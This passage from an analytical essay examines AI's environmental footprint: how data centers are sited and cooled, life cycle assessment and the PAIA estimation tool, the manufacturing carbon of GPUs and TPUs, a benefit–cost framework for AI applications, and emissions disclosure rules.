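According to a slide credited to Mert Demirer, data center locations depend on fiber-optic networks, electricity costs, short network delays and closeness to customers. The slide doesn't list carbon as a factor. It also maps grid congestion, which occurs when transmission lines are too full to carry more power. Wind power may go unused on one side of a full line while expensive plants have to start up on the other. A data center on the first side can use the surplus, while one on the second makes the shortage worse, a difference that annual average carbon intensity doesn't show.

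A data center site that is best for the grid may still be bad for people living nearby. *The Cloud Next Door* (Ngata, Bashir and colleagues, 2025), which Olivetti co-authored, studies Northern Virginia's "Data Center Alley." It combines measurements with qualitative research on health, water, noise, infrastructure and household costs to examine who benefits and who is harmed. Carbon calculations miss these local effects because they count a ton the same wherever it comes from.

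Some of the evidence on data center noise is thin. According to *Data Centers* (2026), a critique that focuses on Brazil, Ngata and colleagues recorded 28.0 decibels in a neighborhood about 60 meters from a data center and 22.3 in one about 3 kilometers away. Both are quieter than a typical whisper, and two neighborhoods are too few to separate the data center's noise from other differences between them. The critique accepts that local research is worthwhile but reasonably objects to using Virginia's results as a general argument against data centers.

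Local objections matter to companies whether or not each one is well founded. *Beyond PUE* (2026) gives an estimate that local opposition helped delay or cancel $156 billion of US data center projects in 2025.

### Cooling

Operators usually judge how efficiently a data center is cooled and powered by its power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use. A PUE of 1.2 means that cooling, power conversion and other overhead add 20 percent to the computers' electricity use. *Beyond PUE* points out that a data center can have an excellent PUE while drawing drinking water from a stressed aquifer.

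Air cooling uses fans to blow cool air past the servers. Liquid cooling pipes a coolant to the chips or immerses the servers in a fluid that doesn't conduct electricity. Liquids can carry far more heat than air out of a small space. Liquid cooling need not consume much water, because the same fluid recirculates. Water use depends on how the building releases the heat outside.

Evaporating water is an effective way to do it, and takes roughly 1.5 liters per kilowatt-hour of heat. A dry system avoids this but may need electric chillers. For illustration, take a data center producing 100 megawatts of heat and a chiller that removes five units of heat per unit of electricity:

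- evaporation: about 150,000 liters of water an hour
- dry chiller: 20 megawatts of extra power, or 8 tons of carbon dioxide an hour at 400 grams per kilowatt-hour

The actual difference is smaller, because evaporative systems also need electricity for pumps and fans, and many power plants evaporate water to generate the extra electricity that chillers use. A chiller is probably the better choice in a dry region with clean power, and evaporative cooling is probably better in a rainy region that burns coal. In cold weather, outside air can often provide much of the cooling.

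Olivetti's slides also include radiative cooling, which Les Norford and Caitlin Mueller propose to build into the data center's structure. Surfaces coated to reflect sunlight would send heat to the sky as infrared radiation. This needs little power and no water, but a lot of area. Even at an optimistic 200 watts per square meter, the 100-megawatt data center would need half a square kilometer of radiating surface, so the method seems more likely to supplement other cooling than to replace it.

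The slides suggest sending waste heat to district heating networks in winter and using it in warm weather to drive absorption chillers, which run on heat instead of a compressor. District heating works only with customers nearby, and absorption chillers usually need hotter water than an air-cooled data center can supply. Most of the climate benefit comes from neighbors burning less fuel.

### Nuclear power and MIT's data center project

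Emilio Baglietto proposes pairing data centers with medium-to-large nuclear power stations on a local grid. This would provide low-carbon power day and night, and shorter connections would reduce transmission losses. The design is also meant to cool dense racks without large water sources. The slides include no cost or construction time, which are the obvious objections for companies that want power within a year or two.

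Reactors also have to stop for refueling, so a local grid needs backup or a link to the main one. Bashir notes on another slide that clusters of training computers cause large power swings, whereas a nuclear plant is cheapest to run at a steady output. Batteries or software would have to smooth out the swings. Shifting computing to other times would save little carbon, since the power would be equally clean at every hour. Hanafy and colleagues found this in hydropowered Quebec, where their most flexible policy cut carbon emissions by only 2 percent.

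Many of the same ideas appear in the MIT Climate Project's *Designing Data Centers of the Future*, a research area that MIT opened to faculty proposals in 2025. The description doesn't name Olivetti, although she directs one of the Climate Project's missions. MIT wants quiet data centers that run on clean power, cool themselves without water, reuse their heat and supply backup power to their communities in emergencies. So far these are aims, without measured results. MIT also wants to design smaller ones as test sites for new cooling systems and flexible power use, where researchers could measure water and electricity use together.

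## Measuring the footprint and weighing it against the benefits

Anyone deciding whether to replace a server needs to know how much carbon was emitted in making it. No meter measures this, as Olivetti explains in Intel's undated podcast *Carbon footprinting*, so analysts have to calculate it from models of factories and supply chains. She was working on those models long before generative AI became popular.

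### Life cycle assessment and PAIA

An LCA has four steps. The analyst first sets the goal and scope, which includes choosing a functional unit, the amount of useful service over which to compare impacts. The second step is to inventory the materials, energy and emissions at each stage of the product's life. The third step converts the inventory into impacts such as climate change, water use or metal depletion. Finally, the analyst interprets the results and checks whether the uncertainties could overturn them.

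The standard leaves many choices open, such as whether to count the building that houses a server. Industries can agree on "product category rules" to settle these choices, but Olivetti told Intel that no global body governs these rules and that the existing standards are too loose for reliable comparisons between products.

A full LCA of a computer is also slow. By the time the analyst has accounted for every screw and every step in the chip factory, the manufacturer may have moved on to another model. Olivetti and her MIT colleague Randolph Kirchain described a shortcut in 2012, the Product Attribute to Impact Algorithm (PAIA). The user enters a few easy-to-find attributes, such as a laptop's screen size, configuration and place of manufacture, or a chip's die size (the area of silicon) and process generation (how fine the circuits are). PAIA uses these to estimate the materials and manufacturing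 steps, then multiplies them by emission factors. The place of manufacture matters because chip factories use a lot of electricity, and its carbon intensity varies by location.

PAIA gives a range as well as a best estimate. Dell used it to estimate the footprint of its Latitude 5510 laptop at 348 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent, with a standard deviation of 67. Suppose a rival laptop scores 300 with the same standard deviation. If the errors are independent, the difference of 48 kilograms has a standard deviation of about 95, and there is only about a 70 percent chance that the Dell has the larger footprint. The comparison is more reliable if both estimates share errors, such as an emission factor that is too high for every screen, because shared errors partly cancel out.

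The method can also identify which missing data matter most. *Carbon Footprinting of Electronics* (2017), from the Olivetti Group at MIT, reports that the footprint of an average 2013 microprocessor had an uncertainty of 100 percent, but that specifying 3 of 150 production parameters would reduce that uncertainty to 10 percent. This is a strong argument for asking chipmakers for a few carefully chosen data points, although it helps only if they provide them.

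The industry has been more willing to use PAIA internally than to let regulators use it. In 2011 the US Environmental Protection Agency considered PAIA for its Energy Star label. In *EPA's Proposal to Expand ENERGY STAR Program Requirements*, Salaets (2011) objected on behalf of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group for the industry that sponsored the tool. He argued that PAIA could find "hotspots" in a supply chain but could not compare products, because it relied on generic and possibly outdated data. Two laptops with the same attributes would get similar scores even if one came from a much cleaner factory.

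That objection was technically fair, and it also suited companies that didn't want to be ranked. Salaets thought data good enough to tell products apart were at least two process generations away, or three to four years at the pace he gives. Six years later, the Olivetti Group at MIT was still warning that differences between products might be smaller than the margin of error.

Computer makers also use the tool for servers. *SCARIF* (2024) collects PAIA-based reports from Dell, HP and Lenovo, in which the manufacturing footprint of a server ranges from 423 to 15,593 kilograms. Most of that range probably reflects real differences in the machines' components. But it makes "a server" nearly useless as a unit for estimating embodied carbon, and the round 1,000 kilograms often used in examples could be far off for a particular machine.

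### The manufacturing footprint of AI chips

Until recently there was hardly any good data on AI chips. Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2026), in *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production*, estimated the footprint of 174 Nvidia workstation cards released since 2013. They added up the footprints of the GPU's silicon and the memory, plus a fixed amount for everything else. They estimated that making one card emitted about 50 kilograms for the earliest models and about 200 for recent ones.

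For the H100, they could compare their result with Nvidia's own, in kilograms per card:

| Part | Morand and colleagues | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 176 | 68 |
| GPU | 16 | 42 |
| Everything else | 33 | 53 |
| Total | 225 | 164 |

The two totals are consistent in magnitude, as Morand and colleagues say, but their components agree much less well, and errors in opposite directions seem to hide some of the disagreement. Their GPU figure is probably too low because it uses data from a 2016–2017 Intel factory that made older, coarser chips. At 1.84 kilograms per gigabyte, their memory figure implies that they assumed about 96 gigabytes, but the H100s on Nvidia's standard eight-card board have 80 each. Using 80 would lower their total to about 197 kilograms.

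The upward trend is also less certain than it looks. The model assumes that a square centimeter of memory chip holds the same amount of data every year. But memory has become denser, so the model overestimates how much extra silicon the added gigabytes required. It also ignores the shift to finer GPU circuits, which makes it underestimate the increase in footprint. The footprint per card has very likely risen, but the fourfold increase is a rough estimate.

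A busy chip's electricity use still causes more emissions than its manufacture. A card drawing an assumed 700 watts continuously, on a grid that emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, causes 6.7 kilograms of emissions a day and passes the higher estimate of its manufacturing footprint in about five weeks. At 50 grams per kilowatt-hour, this takes nearly nine months. Morand and colleagues estimate that manufacturing the cards Nvidia sold for AI in the year to September 2024 emitted about 700,000 tons, with a range of 430,000 to 1.07 million. That is well under 1 percent of the roughly 175 million tons a year implied by the IEA's projection for data centers, but the manufacturing estimate excludes the rest of the servers, the buildings and other companies' chips.

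Carbon is also only one of the impacts. Making a graphics card depletes metals, and nearly all of that depletion comes from parts other than the GPU and memory, such as the circuit board and heat sink. Morand and colleagues find that metal depletion per card stayed about constant, but they had assumed a constant value for those parts, so their result is weak evidence of the real trend.

Google has published a life-cycle assessment of its AI chips (TPUs). Verheyden and Eeckhout, in *Characterizing the Intergenerational Carbon Footprint of AI Infrastructure*, use it to compare three generations, whose manufacturing carbon footprints are 386, 402 and 692 kilograms. Counting both manufacturing and electricity, the newest does 2.93 times as much computing per gram of carbon as the oldest. Verheyden and Eeckhout describe the 692 kilograms as the footprint of a server with eight TPUs, but the monthly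 emissions they list beside it correspond to a power draw of about 300 watts, which fits one chip, not eight. Dividing the 692 kilograms by eight may therefore give a per-chip footprint that is eight times too small.

Verheyden and Eeckhout's headline result, a 359-fold increase in the fleet's emissions, comes from a scenario in which Google's hardware has to keep up with the growth in computing used to train the largest models. That computing increased 677-fold between the first and last chip, but a company's whole workload needn't grow as fast as its biggest training run. In their other scenario, each generation of chips does the same amount of work and the old chips keep running. Emissions rise 1.44-fold while the total work triples.

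Estimates also differ because a company can spread a machine's embodied carbon evenly over its life or assign more of it to the early years. In *CarbonSim*, Hans, Zhao and Lee (2026) tested both methods on five ordinary processors from 2009 to 2022 and found that front-loading makes new machines look worse and old ones better. Neither method changes what the factory emitted, which is the same sunk carbon problem that arises in scheduling. *CarbonClarity* (2025) offers a more useful approach, in which chip designers consider the full range of possible embodied carbon throughout the design process and look for options that do well across that range.

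### The benefit–cost framework

An LCA can establish that a chatbot's answer emitted half a gram of carbon dioxide, but not whether the answer was worth it. The 2024 paper tries to extend LCA to that question. Bashir and colleagues divide the impacts of an AI application into three levels:

- **Computing:** making, powering and disposing of the hardware. These impacts are nearly all costs.
- **Immediate application:** what changes when people use the tool, such as the time a search takes or the quality of its answer.
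- **Wider system:** rebound, job losses, competition for electricity, and changes in what people buy or believe.

Like an LCA, the evaluation starts by defining a scope and a functional unit. Bashir and colleagues suggest a query result as one possible unit for generative AI. They recommend short study periods, because the technology changes quickly, and narrow, consistent boundaries rather than global totals. They also want a "consequential" analysis, which counts what changes because the application exists. If a new data center causes a gas plant to run more, the analysis should count the resulting emissions even if the grid is clean on average.

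The next element is the baseline, which they regard as the biggest gap in current methods. For each application, users and specialists would agree on what people did before generative AI. The baseline includes older machine learning, so that generative AI doesn't get credit for something an existing algorithm already did. Scenarios then vary the model, hardware or task. A baseline could also provide a threshold for counting an application as clearly beneficial.

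The last element is the data inventory, in which developers would report training and everyday use separately. They would also have to include data storage and any shortening of hardware lifetimes. Outsiders should be able to find, reuse and check the data.

One of the paper's two examples, an AI model that proposes a new battery material, is close to Olivetti's own research. The evaluation would follow the material from design through synthesis and manufacturing to use, and identify what the model improved at each stage. Discovering a material faster has no environmental benefit until someone makes the material and it replaces something worse, and cheaper batteries could also increase consumption.

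### The search example

The other example is a hypothetical model called SearchAId, which runs on GPUs and replaces an ordinary Google search, which runs on conventional processors. The computing footprint includes the energy, carbon and water used for each answer, a share of the training (or, for the search engine, of building its index), and a share of the hardware. Bashir and colleagues offer two ways to compare the benefits. An analyst can hold the number of requests fixed and compare the quality of the answers, or hold the quality fixed and count the requests needed to reach it.

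The original example has no numbers, so the following ones are invented. An ordinary search uses 0.3 watt-hours, and a SearchAId prompt uses 1.5 watt-hours, five times as much. One prompt replaces three searches. The user's laptop draws 30 watts, and finding the answer takes six minutes by search or two minutes with SearchAId.

| Functional unit and boundary | Search | SearchAId | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
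| One request, data center only | 0.3 Wh | 1.5 Wh | 5 |
| One answered question, data center only | 0.9 Wh | 1.5 Wh | 5/3, or about 1.7 |
| One answered question, with the laptop | 3.9 Wh | 2.5 Wh | About 0.6 |
| A day's questions, data center only, if SearchAId users ask 20 and search users 10 | 9 Wh | 30 Wh | About 3.3 |

SearchAId uses five times as much energy per request but only five-thirds as much per answered question. Counting the laptop's energy use as well makes SearchAId the better option, provided that the user switches the laptop off four minutes sooner. If they keep using it for something else, a consequential analysis shouldn't count that saving. If easier searching leads people to ask twice as many questions, the data center's energy use rises further, although the extra answers may be worth something to them.

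The result also depends on how accurate the answers are. If SearchAId gets a fifth of its answers wrong, and users notice and run three searches to correct each one, the average rises from 1.5 to 1.68 watt-hours per question. If they don't notice, the average stays at 1.5 watt-hours, but users are left misinformed, a harm that the energy figure doesn't include.

### The Net Climate Impact Score

Jennifer Turliuk, an MIT lecturer who did not co-write Olivetti's paper, developed a narrower alternative with her own collaborators, called the Net Climate Impact Score. As Zewe describes it, the score considers an AI project's emissions and other environmental costs along with its potential future environmental benefits. It leaves out most of the social questions in the 2024 framework, such as jobs, but carbon emissions are easier to weigh against carbon savings than against someone's time.

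Predicting the benefits remains difficult. Turliuk suggests that AI could speed up the studies required to connect renewable power to the grid. Suppose it lets a 100-megawatt solar farm connect a year early, at 25 percent average output, replacing power at 400 grams per kilowatt-hour:

100 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.25 × 0.4 tons/MWh ≈ 88,000 tons

A developer who claimed the farm's whole output over 25 years would report a benefit 25 times as large, most of which would have happened anyway. Bashir and colleagues suggest excluding such claims with a test borrowed from voluntary carbon markets. A reduction must be additional (it wouldn't otherwise have occurred), verifiable, immediate and durable. They acknowledge that these markets have their own pitfalls.

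### Would the framework work?

Bashir and colleagues say that a complete framework is beyond the scope of their paper and that a perfect one may never emerge. Putting benefits and costs in common units is one serious difficulty. At 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, a 1.5-watt-hour prompt emits 0.6 grams of carbon dioxide, which costs about a hundredth of a cent at an assumed $200 per ton. Saving one minute for someone who earns $30 an hour is worth 50 cents. On these numbers, the benefit of nearly any prompt that saves time exceeds its carbon cost, and the framework would mostly restrict uses that people don't find helpful.

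Converting effects to money might be the right approach for climate effects alone, but the paper also covers effects with no obvious price, such as misinformation and lost jobs. Leaving those in their own units avoids false precision, but then somebody has to decide how much misinformation or unemployment to accept in exchange for a better search engine.

General-purpose models are also hard to evaluate by application, because the same model may write code, summarize a medical paper and make jokes, each with a different baseline. Its training emissions have to be divided among all these uses, and the share per prompt depends on how long the model stays in service. If training took 50 gigawatt-hours (another invented number), that is 0.5 watt-hours per prompt over 100 billion prompts but only 0.05 over a trillion, and nobody knows the final count when the model comes out. Baselines also change.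 Google has put AI-written summaries in its ordinary search results since 2024, so a comparison with pre-AI search uses a baseline that many users can no longer choose.

The paper names no enforcer and doesn't make clear who would run the evaluation. Under its proposals, company leaders would promote standards, policymakers would set reporting rules, and civil society groups would carry out independent evaluations. Companies hold most of the necessary data and have an interest in the result. The Energy Star dispute is a discouraging precedent because the industry supported the measurement tool but opposed using it in a public label.

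Olivetti and her colleagues reply that people can improve an imperfect evaluation by repeating it, and that "even steps toward this capability will promote necessary transparency". This is a reasonable but limited answer. Even a crude version of the search comparison would show when a company quotes energy per prompt without saying how many prompts a task takes.

It is less clear whether transparency reduces emissions. *LOCO 2026 Lightning Talk Abstracts* (Ezeani, Friday and colleagues, 2026) includes the plan for E-SCOUT, a randomized trial that will give researchers at six or more organizations a dashboard of their computing emissions for six months. Its organizers say it remains unclear how well such tools work, especially over time. Researchers may also respond differently from companies under pressure from investors or regulators.

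### Disclosure rules

Bashir and colleagues were too optimistic about the United States when they cited new laws as a sign that the data would improve. The Securities and Exchange Commission's climate rule of March 2024 would have made large public companies disclose material emissions from their own operations (scope 1) and purchased electricity (scope 2). The commission suspended the rule a month later, before it took effect, and stopped defending it in court in March 2025.

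Even if the rule had been in force, it would have missed much of AI's footprint because it left out scope 3 emissions, which come from a company's suppliers and customers. For an AI developer, these include emissions from manufacturing the chips it buys and, usually, from powering the computers it rents from a cloud company.

Senator Ed Markey's bill, the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2024, lapsed when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025. It would have ordered a federal study and set up a system for companies to report their AI's environmental impacts voluntarily.

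The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, which since August 2025 has required providers of new general-purpose models to document their models' known or estimated energy consumption. Some open-source models are exempt. The requirement is narrower than the "accounting of emissions" expected in the 2024 paper, since it doesn't cover carbon, water or hardware. Providers give the documentation to regulators on request but don't have to publish it.

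A separate EU rule requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use, water use, waste heat and renewable power every year. The public sees only totals for countries and the EU, and the reports don't separate AI from other computing. The two rules therefore provide energy use per model and per site, but not the energy use per answered question needed for a benefit–cost evaluation.

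The Greenhouse Gas Protocol lets companies calculate emissions from electricity in two ways. The location-based method uses the carbon intensity of the local grid, while the market-based method gives credit for clean power the company has contracted to buy. For Google's TPUs, Verheyden and Eeckhout give 366 grams per kilowatt-hour by the first method and 135 by the second, so the reported operational carbon for the same work on the same chip is 63 percent lower. In October 2025 the organization behind the protocol began consulting on stricter rules that would require clean power to come from the same region and hour as the consumption. This would make the market-based figure much more informative.

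### What companies publish

Some AI companies have released figures voluntarily. Google said in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours and emitted 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent. In July 2025, the French developer Mistral published a life-cycle assessment (LCA) of one of its models and reported 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent for a reply of about a page. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours, but he did not explain what he had counted.

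Mistral's figure is 38 times Google's, but its model isn't necessarily 38 times as polluting. Google's number is for a median prompt of unstated length and is lowered to reflect the company's clean power purchases. Neither company's figure covers a long coding job, which can use many times the energy of a short text reply. Without a shared functional unit, a customer can't use these numbers to choose the cleaner service.

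Chipmakers' disclosure is uneven too. Nvidia has published carbon footprints for some recent products, but Morand and colleagues had to leave out the B200 and B300, which made up a growing share of its AI sales from the end of 2024, because they couldn't find the die areas. Die size is one of the few attributes a PAIA-style estimate needs, and Nvidia could publish it without revealing anything about its suppliers.
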